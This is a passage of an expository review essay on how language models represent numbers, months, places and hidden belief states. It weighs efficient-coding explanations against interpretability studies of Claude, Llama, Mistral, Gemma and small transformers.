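Changing a feature's strength also changed what Claude did. One feature responded to many kinds of error in code. When the researchers forced it to three times its normal maximum, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. When they made it strongly negative, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. This is evidence that later stages use the information, the strongest of Baker and colleagues' four conditions. But the researchers chose these examples from millions of features, so they don't show how many others would pass the same test.

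The names of features can also be misleading. Anthropic had another Claude model rate how relevant the bridge was to texts that activated the bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by these ratings, the typical text was irrelevant to the bridge, and only the strongest activations fitted the name. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their features are less specific at weak activations, but argue that strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

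They also found a feature that was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this feature contributed more than any other to Claude's choice of the word "cannot". Because harm is such a common subject, the frequency rule suggests that some feature would represent it. The rule doesn't indicate whether that feature would group credit-card theft with violence, or whether its boundaries would match what people mean by harm.

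## The spacing of numbers in language models

Numbers avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can count how often "7" or "700" appears in a text, and numbers come in a known order. They can also measure the distance between a model's activations for two numbers directly, without a sparse autoencoder. This lets them extend efficient coding's most exact prediction, about how finely a system divides up a quantity, from animals to language models.

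### Weber's law

*Weber's law* states that the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of the things they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 needs about 100 extra grams to notice a change from one kilogram. The ratio, here 10 per cent, is called the *Weber fraction*. Similarly, people take longer to say which of two written digits is larger when the digits are close in value.

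Efficient coding theory can derive the law from how common different magnitudes are. Under Ganguli and Simoncelli's rule, precision should be proportional to frequency. If the frequency of a magnitude s is proportional to 1/s, the room that the code gives to everything between 1 and s is

∫ ds′/s′ = ln s.

The best code is therefore logarithmic. The ranges from 1 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 each get ln 10, or about 2.3, units of room, although the second is 100 times as wide. Since precision falls as 1/s, the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to s, which is Weber's law.

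Other codes can produce the same behaviour. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, define sensitivity as

D(s) = |μ′(s)| / σ(s),

where μ(s) is the average internal response to s, μ′(s) is its slope, and σ(s) is the size of the noise. A logarithmic response with constant noise makes D proportional to 1/s, but so does an evenly spaced response whose noise grows in proportion to s. Measuring someone's sensitivity cannot separate the two. Zhou and colleagues add that more than a century of searching for physiological evidence of the logarithmic response has been inconclusive. In an open language model, researchers can inspect the internal response itself.

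### Distances between 26 numbers

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, did this in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, published in March 2026. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The main models were the chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, as an exploratory check.

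Cacioli first counted six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in a public collection of web pages, as a stand-in for the models' training text. The frequency of an integer s fell roughly as s to the power −0.77, somewhat more slowly than 1/s.

Cacioli then gave each model 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each in five short sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity", averaged each number's activations over the five sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. If the numbers are evenly spaced, the distance between a and b should depend on |a − b|. If the spacing is logarithmic, it should depend on |log a − log b|. A third formula, |a^β − b^β|, covers the cases in between. A β of 1 means even spacing, and a β close to 0 means practically logarithmic spacing. Cacioli also gave the models 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 physical distances,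 from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three quantities and 16 later layers. In Llama's best-fitting layers, the distances between numbers had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 with even spacing. The evidence for durations was less clear, because a formula with an adjustable β fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers.

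A model that represented only a number's digit count would also space numbers roughly logarithmically, because digit count grows with the logarithm. Cacioli found that digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in distances, while the logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 per cent. A set of 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency showed no such ordering. Llama's spacing was already logarithmic before chat training, so it probably comes from learning to predict text.

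### More compression than the frequencies imply

These results have the form that the theory predicts. But the rule also specifies how much compression a given set of frequencies should produce, and the measured frequencies do not follow 1/s exactly. Cacioli's paper does not include the following calculation. If frequency is proportional to s^(−0.77), the room given to everything up to s grows as

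∫ s′^(−0.77) ds′ ∝ s^0.23,

so β should be about 0.23. The measured β for numbers was about 0.01 in every model. The difference is easier to see as shares of the total room between 1 and 1,000:

| Spacing | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (β = 1) | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Implied by the frequencies (β = 0.23) | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Measured (β = 0.01) | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The theory is right that small numbers get far more room than even spacing would give them, but it underestimates how much more. Cacioli considers 0.77 close enough to 1, arguing that any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. But by the rule above, an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root code, in which the numbers from 1 to 10 get only 7 per cent of the room. If the theory allows that much variation, finding nearly perfect logarithmic spacing is weak support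 for it.

Minimising squared error instead makes the mismatch worse, because precision is then proportional to the cube root of frequency, which gives a β of about 0.74. To get the measured spacing, precision would have to be proportional to frequency to the power 1.3, so that a number twice as common got about 2.4 times the precision. Gradient descent favours common features and might give common numbers this much extra precision, but the study did not test that.

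Cacioli suggests that the strong compression could also arise because language models lack the metabolic limits of brains, or because numbers have to share a few thousand dimensions with everything else the model represents. These explanations are compatible, but the first depends on the absence of a resource limit and the second on the presence of one. If a theory allows either to explain the same result, it cannot predict the amount of compression without a separate measurement of the limit. The estimate of β may also be misleading, because Cacioli fitted only three curves and the method cannot rule out other smooth ones.

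### Spacing that the model may not use

If the models use this spacing to compare numbers, their mistakes should follow Weber's law. Cacioli asked them to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 79 per cent of the time and did better when the ratio between the quantities was larger. Its Weber fraction was about 20 per cent, within the human range of 10 to 25 per cent, although the confidence interval ran from 4 to 36 per cent. Mistral's Weber fraction was 53 per cent, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

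Mistral's result is hard to interpret because the model also scored 50 per cent on a control task with ordinary digits, where it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers. Both models got more than 97 per cent of digit comparisons right in another part of the study, so the format of the question may have mattered more than how Mistral represents numbers.

Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though the spacing of these quantities was also logarithmic. But the questions mixed units, and the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not especially similar, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. Cacioli registered a plan to switch to a single unit if this problem arose, but did not run that version.

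Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found independent evidence that models can represent a comparison without answering it correctly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, they asked seven open models of similar size questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing information and reliably using it.

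To test more directly whether the spacing affects the answers, Cacioli also found the direction in which activations change as the logarithm of a number grows, and pushed them along it. In Llama's layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. In Mistral the ratio fell less, from 2.9 to 2.3, but the effect shrank to about a tenth of its size in the earlier layer.

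These effects were small, at most about three percentage points, and the test was exploratory. The registered version used ordinary digits, on which the models made too few mistakes for a push to matter. The direction is also uncertain because Cacioli estimated it in 4,096 dimensions from only 26 numbers. The later layers may use size in a way that pushing along a single direction cannot reveal.

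Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found a similar change between layers in Mistral 7B. Replacing the activations at the digits of a number in an addition problem changed the answer considerably before layer 14 and hardly at all after layer 20. By then, only replacing the activations at the last token of the question had much effect. A number's activations may therefore stay neatly spaced after the model has stopped using them. Yuchi and colleagues also found that models tended to compare numbers more accurately when the numbers' size could be read more accurately from their first three layers. Forecasters of model behaviour should therefore pay less attention to the layer with the neatest spacing.

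### The spread around each number

In animals, the noise in internal estimates of magnitude grows in proportion to the magnitude. Cacioli argues in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (April 2026) that a system with a fixed noise budget should show both this pattern and logarithmic spacing. Cacioli reused the activations from the two main models and from Llama before chat training, and measured how widely the activations for each number spread across the five sentences. If this spread were proportional to the number, s, it would grow as s to the power 1.

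The spread instead fell as numbers got larger, in all three models and all 16 later layers. The exponent was about −0.04 for the whole activation. Along the direction that separates small numbers from large ones, it was −0.19 in the chat version of Llama, so the spread at 1,000 was about a quarter of the spread at 1. Common numbers had more spread than rare ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts, and concludes that the text alone can produce the logarithmic spacing but that noise that rises with the size of the number may require a metabolic limit.

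However, it is doubtful that a logarithmic code should have rising noise. In the formula from Zhou and colleagues, logarithmic spacing gives Weber's law when the noise is constant. If the noise also grew in proportion to s, sensitivity would fall as 1/s², rather than as 1/s, as Weber's law requires. The appropriate prediction for these activations is an exponent of 0, and −0.04 is close to that.

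The formula also makes it possible to combine the two studies, which none of these papers does. With β at 0.01, the slope of the response falls as s^(−0.99). Dividing this slope by the spread, which falls as s^(−0.19), gives a sensitivity that falls as s^(−0.80), close to the exponent of −0.77 for frequency. The same calculation gives exponents of −0.78 for Mistral and about −0.9 for Llama before chat training. On this measure, precision in the chat models is nearly proportional to frequency after all, as the efficient coding rule requires.

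This agreement depends on using the spread along one direction, since the spread of the whole activation gives an exponent of about −0.95. Differences between five fixed sentences are also a poor substitute for random noise, because they may contain information the model uses. The calculation came after the measurements, so it is best treated as a prediction to test on other models.

### Lines, circles and digits

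Zhu and colleagues trained a readout to predict the logarithm of each number and found that a weighted sum of the model's activations gives it. They called the number code linear, which Cacioli takes as a rival to logarithmic spacing, but their result does not mean that the numbers are evenly spaced. The readout was also imprecise, coming within 1 per cent of the true number less than half the time.

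AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reported compressed spacing before Cacioli did, in *Number Representations in LLMs*, but the result depended on how they measured it. They found compression along the direction of greatest variance but not along a direction fitted to the numbers' values. In one model, Pythia 2.8B, random letter strings of matching lengths showed almost the same compression as numbers, so some of the effect may come from string length.

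Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit separately, as a position on its own circle, like the dials of a combination lock. They recovered all the digits of a number from the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 91 per cent of the time. When they tried to read out the whole value in a similar way, they succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The models' mistakes also fit this account. When Llama added several numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. Noise in a single estimate of size would instead produce answers slightly above or below the correct one.

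Circles also appear in work that describes the code as a set of waves. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a readout built from sine waves decodes numbers almost perfectly from several models' initial activations for them, though OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this to later layers and ordinary sentences, where accuracy was usually above 90 per cent.

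A model can have all these codes at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 approximately as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a line that gives the size of the number a. The circle with T = 10 gives its last digit, and the one with T = 2 gives whether it is even. Removing these dimensions from GPT-J, an older open model, hurt its addition about as much as removing everything in the number's activations. The circles matter more than the line for addition, while a rough comparison of two numbers needs mainly their size.

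The code a study finds depends partly on the numbers it uses. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards in Cacioli's sample, 16 end in 0, so a code for the last digit would barely vary among them. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli never ran that analysis. The study therefore shows how the models space numbers on a large scale, but is little evidence against circles.

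Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar the two numbers were in every pair from 0 to 999. The ratings reflected both the sizes of the numbers and the characters used to write them. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variance, the number of characters that differ explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 73 per cent.

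Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J spaces the numbers from 0 to 99 roughly evenly along a line, which conflicts with logarithmic spacing. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, 10 would be at the midpoint. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithm looks straight over a narrow range, but this range is too wide for that to explain the conflict. The spacing may differ between models, or between the direction of greatest variance and the distances in the whole space.

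### Changing the numbers in the text

The circles show a limit to what frequencies can predict. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text. To test whether frequency was enough, they trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on altered versions of the same text.

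In one version, they replaced every number with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies the same. The periodic patterns survived in the model's activations, but a linear readout could no longer identify a number's last digit better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the readout scored 85 on the original text and 29 when they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated passages. The model needed information about which numbers occur with which words and with each other to form a usable code for the last digit.

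The result also depended on the network and the training method. An LSTM, an older type of language network, developed a stronger pattern with period 10 than the transformer did, but the last digits of numbers could not be read from it. Training the transformer with Muon gave a score of 85, compared with 72 for AdamW, a more common method. In separate models trained only on addition, the periods depended on the base in which the sums were written. The remainders that could be read were those for division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15.

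Efficient coding theory predicts that if large numbers were as common as small ones in the training text, the spacing should become even. Fu and colleagues did not examine whether changing the frequencies changes the spacing. Cacioli acknowledges that without training models on text with altered number frequencies, the link between the frequencies and logarithmic spacing is only a correlation.

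## Months, cities and hidden states in transformers

The experiments with altered text showed that a language model's code for numbers depends on which words appear together as well as how often each one appears. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the same kind of information to derive how a model will arrange months, years and places. A second theory, from the mathematics of prediction, concerns what a model has to keep track of as it reads. With each theory, researchers can calculate a specific shape from the data and then look for it in a network.

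### Word vectors as a compressed table

Karkada and colleagues start with word embedding models such as word2vec. These simple language models give every word a fixed list of numbers, its vector, and learn only from which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* is a table with an entry for every pair of words:

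Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

If two words are unrelated, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ and their entry is 0. The entry is 2/3 if they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and −2 if they never occur together. Unless two words occur together far more or far less often than they would by chance, their entry is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ). The average of this logarithm over the pairs in a text is the mutual information between nearby words.

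In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that training such a model is roughly the same as choosing vectors wᵢ that minimise

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all pairs. If each vector has d numbers, the best choice keeps the d strongest *eigenmodes* of the table. An eigenmode is a pattern of values, one per word, that keeps its shape and only changes in size when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it changes, its eigenvalue, measures its strength. Each surviving mode supplies one coordinate of every vector.

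Principal components are the best linear compression for the same mathematical reason, so this is efficient coding in a narrow sense, with d as the resource limit. But the sum weights every pair of words equally, however rare, so the code is optimal for the table rather than for the text the table was built from.

### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues found that the months have a *translation symmetry*, meaning that how often two of them occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the gap between them. For example, January and March are about as closely associated as June and August.

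The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. The table then has four eigenmodes:

| Spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The first mode is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two put spring opposite autumn and summer opposite winter, all at the same distance from the centre. A code that can hold only these modes places the seasons on a circle in calendar order. Different matrix entries would change the eigenvalues but not the patterns, as long as each entry depends only on the gap between the two seasons.

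For the twelve months, the patterns are waves that repeat once a year, twice a year, and so on. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the gap. If σ is the gap over which it falls by a factor of about 2.7, in units of half a year, the wave that repeats n times a year has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

With σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The first wave forms the circle and accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance among the months. The second bends the circle into a saddle, a shape other researchers had already noticed in language models. This derivation also explains the circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' small networks.

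The power of the waves, aₙ², falls roughly as 1/n² once n is large. Natural scenes have the same kind of spectrum, and their principal components are also waves, because the correlation between two points in a photograph depends mainly on the distance between them. The retina flattens this spectrum in bright light, but a word embedding keeps it and gives the slowest waves the most power. Both are efficient codes in some sense, so the symmetry of the data is not enough to predict how much power each wave gets.

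### Years, places and exceptions

Historical years lie on a line with two ends, so the waves along it do not have to complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the first three coordinates complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first two coordinates trace a horseshoe, and the later ones add ripples to it.

To test this, Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts instead of fitting it to the vectors. The predicted curves closely matched those from both models, although the comparison is mainly visual. The theory predicted the right frequencies and relative amplitudes but usually not the right absolute amplitudes. They attribute the errors in absolute amplitude to a simplifying assumption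 that the table has no negative eigenvalues, when about half of the real ones are negative.

Other researchers had already found the circles and ripples, so the theory explains these rather than predicting them. But it also makes new predictions. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 vectors followed the curves they had calculated.

The word counts do not account for several exceptions. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion persisted through every layer when the prompt was only the month's name, but it faded when the prompt began "The month of the year is". The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years break the symmetry. Gemma reads years digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar.

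The strongest mode in Gemma's activations for American states separated states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this mode out, and the next ones varied slowly across the map, much as a theory based only on the distances between states would predict. They set the theory's two constants for the states by eye, so this is a weaker test than the one on months. Predicting the strongest mode would also have required knowing how Gemma splits words into tokens.

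Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that a linear readout can recover dates and places from a language model. The theory also explains this result, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For many evenly spaced words on a ring, the nth wave accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance in position, so the first wave recovers 61 per cent and the first ten recover 94 per cent. Karkada and colleagues decoded the years from 1900 to 2020 and confirmed that the error falls at the predicted rate. A successful linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a model stores a quantity along a straight line, which also matters for the dispute over how models space numbers.

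### Filling a gap in the table

If the circle came only from months appearing together, it should disappear without those pairs. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table, setting every entry between two months to zero, the value for unrelated words. The resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The products of these vectors also came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

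The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December, and "beach" with August. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and the time of year t multiplies its frequency by 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is largest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, then averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year. If N words vary with the season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N. The months contribute only 144 entries however large N is, so deleting these hardly changes the strongest modes.

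In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. As expected, the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, because they are not associated with seasons.

Limited capacity helps here because vectors with enough dimensions could reproduce the edited table, including its gap, while vectors with fewer dimensions keep the pattern that many words share and lose the exception. This is a good small example of what the natural abstraction hypothesis describes, a low-dimensional summary that a learner can reach from many parts of the data.

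It also suggests a way to predict which concepts a network will represent, as well as how it will arrange them. The time of year should get its own coordinates because it affects so many words, as should any other variable with an equally broad effect. Karkada and colleagues extended their model to include yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word is singular or plural. Each property gets its own eigenvalue, so the theory could in principle rank the properties against the seasons and predict which ones a code of a given size would keep. They did not try this ranking on real text. They chose months, years and states in advance and predicted their layout.

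### Keeping track of a hidden state

A word's vector is the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activations also depend on what came before. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* what the activations must contain for the model to predict well. They trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

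The best possible predictor computes the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the *belief state*, a technical term that doesn't imply that a network has beliefs.

One of their examples repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who starts at an unknown position should update as follows:

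| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A first token of 1 could be the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed position always produces a 1 and the random position does so half the time, so the token is twice as likely to be the fixed 1.

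In the last two rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs are different. Suppose the next token is 0. After "1, then 0", it must be the fixed 0, so a 1 will follow. After "0, then 1", it must be the random digit, so a 0 will follow. A network that merged the two cases would predict the next token just as well but would make mistakes on the one after it.

In general, if η is the current belief, the belief after token x is

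η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in a given state, produces x and moves to a given next state. Dividing by the denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

### A fractal in the activations

The most striking test used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. If the three states start out equally likely, observing an A changes their probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A raises the first state's probability to 0.97. If the second token is B instead, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

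Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The token A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle towards one corner, and B and C do the same towards the other two. Every further token makes smaller copies of these copies, so the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process, then looked for it in a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per token in each layer. They used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that brought Wa + c closest to the correct belief for each set of activations a. The resulting points reproduced the fractal in fine detail. Weights fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the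 triangle, so the regression had not simply forced the activations into the fractal.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next token determine the belief, so this result can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token predictions. Another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, can separate the two. There, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). No pair of tokens in this process is correlated, so Karkada and colleagues' table would contain only zeros and predict no structure.

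These predictions are unusually strong because the researchers derived a complicated shape from the data and then found it. However, the theory does not determine where the shape will appear or in what form. For the three-bit process, it appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. They also mention a transformer built by hand to solve the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linearity found in trained networks does not follow from the theory.

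The architecture can change the shape too. The update rule works one token at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, handles them all in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found a different fractal right after the attention step of a one-layer transformer. The paper explained it by assuming that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token. With the Mess3 probabilities above, two As would then give the first state a "probability" of about 1.29 instead of 0.97. The rest of the layer turns this fractal into the correct one. Here the kind of code allowed, one of the four things efficient coding theory needs, explains a shape that the researchers had not expected.

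### Cheaper ways to hold a belief

Belief states group inputs in much the same way as the information bottleneck, since two pasts lead to the same belief only if they support the same predictions about the whole future. But the bottleneck also penalizes storing information, whereas the belief calculation determines what perfect prediction requires, however much information must be stored.

Networks can still economize in how they represent a process, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expected networks to use the smallest description. Some processes have an especially compact description in the mathematics of quantum states, although they involve no quantum physics. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports that networks trained on such processes matched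 the compact description better than they matched ordinary approximations with limited memory.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared two codes. They combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, so that each token recorded the output of all five. A joint code for every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately needs two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, and loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The network still used the smaller code when it was 480 units wide and could have held the joint one.

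The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the networks predicted better.

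This is the closest that work on belief states comes to efficient coding, because the networks at first used a compact code even though it was less accurate. But the wider networks had plenty of capacity, and the researchers used no weight decay. A better explanation may be that gradient descent learns strong patterns first, as with orientation in image networks. The correlations between the five processes are probably a weaker signal than the processes themselves, though the study did not test this explanation.

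*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to processes that respond to each other, which the researchers call agents. If two agents have three hidden states each and the second has three possible actions, a joint code needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate codes need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10. Their transformers represented the two agents separately. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those appropriate for the new belief, although this did not work for every process they tried.

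Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any sequence with two parts can be described as two agents interacting, so the description alone does not establish that the data contain two agents. The description is useful when it saves dimensions, but they found that the saving can disappear when the observer sees only a coarse version of what the agents do. Text is a very incomplete record of people's behaviour, so this exception could matter a great deal to whether a network trained on text about people forms a separate concept of each person.

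### Beliefs in large language models

Researchers can calculate the correct beliefs for an artificial process but not for ordinary text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested existing language models on artificial sequences. The study used six open models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters in the form "F Q V F Q", with no explanation.

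The models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear readout from the best layer explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because readouts also did surprisingly well on control sequences that lacked the longer-range patterns. But the gap in readout performance between the real and control sequences was larger for the processes where the theory predicted it would be.

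Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations for the last ten letters. The models' predictions shifted towards those appropriate for the new belief, and injecting a random belief did not have this effect. The experiment does not show whether the models use the part of the belief that matters only for later tokens. That part distinguishes this theory from simple next-token prediction. The researchers had also selected processes that language models can learn to predict well.

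A transformer may not need to keep a complete belief in one place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention can look up earlier tokens whenever they become useful, so next-token training does not guarantee a compact summary of the past. The paper's method adds a second objective, which is to predict the network's next internal state from its current one and the next token. At the optimum, this forces each internal state to be a belief state.

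In ordinary text, nobody knows what the hidden states are. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for them in Gemma 2 9B by grouping sparse autoencoder features and looking for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, on at least one of two sets of examples, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three groups of randomly chosen features passed this test on either set.

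The most convincing group seemed to represent grammatical person, with first, second and third person at the corners. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the generated text as expected more often than in any other group. But one of the random groups scored nearly as well (0.36 against 0.42), and an evaluating model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Because the method finds candidates in a trained model, it also does not test whether someone could have predicted grammatical person from the text.

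### States that do not fit

Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that, for realistic text, a complete belief would need more dimensions than the network has. The network would have to compress the belief, and they left open which parts it would keep.

Earlier work on prediction had already added the missing limit on complexity. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) presents a method that compresses the past, judging the result by how well it predicts the future. Without a limit on complexity, the method recovers the *causal states*, which are groups of pasts with identical predictions, but under a limit it also merges pasts whose predictions are only similar. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) argues that such a limit is unavoidable for many, perhaps most, processes because storing their causal states would take infinite memory.

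A limit on memory does not always determine which distinctions a learner keeps. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) gives the example of a cycle through four positions. Remembering the exact position takes two bits and provides two bits of information about the future, while a one-bit memory provides one. Because this ratio is constant, the bottleneck formula favours keeping everything if β is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. With one bit of memory, any division of the four positions into two pairs predicts the future equally well, so two efficient learners could form different categories.

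Language is less symmetrical, so some distinctions must matter more for prediction than others. A perfect predictor would have to keep track of whether a passage describes harm, because that changes the probabilities of what comes next. For the same reason, it would have to track the passage's tense, its author's spelling habits and nearly anything else a reader could notice. To forecast which of these a network of limited size will represent, someone would again need to know how much each one matters for prediction, and nobody has calculated that for ordinary text.

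## Colour words and everyday categories in people and language models

Colour is a favourable test of whether efficient coding can predict human concepts, because it is one of the few everyday subjects for which researchers have calculated which distinctions a limited code should keep. People can tell apart far more colours than any language has common names for, so a set of colour words is a compressed code, and different languages compress colours differently. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name the same 330 coloured chips.

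### Colour names close to the limit

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compared these languages and American English with the bottleneck's theoretical limit. In the paper's model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, from which a listener must infer the colour. The speaker's idea of each chip's colour is slightly imprecise, and the model represents it as a bell-shaped probability distribution around that chip in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

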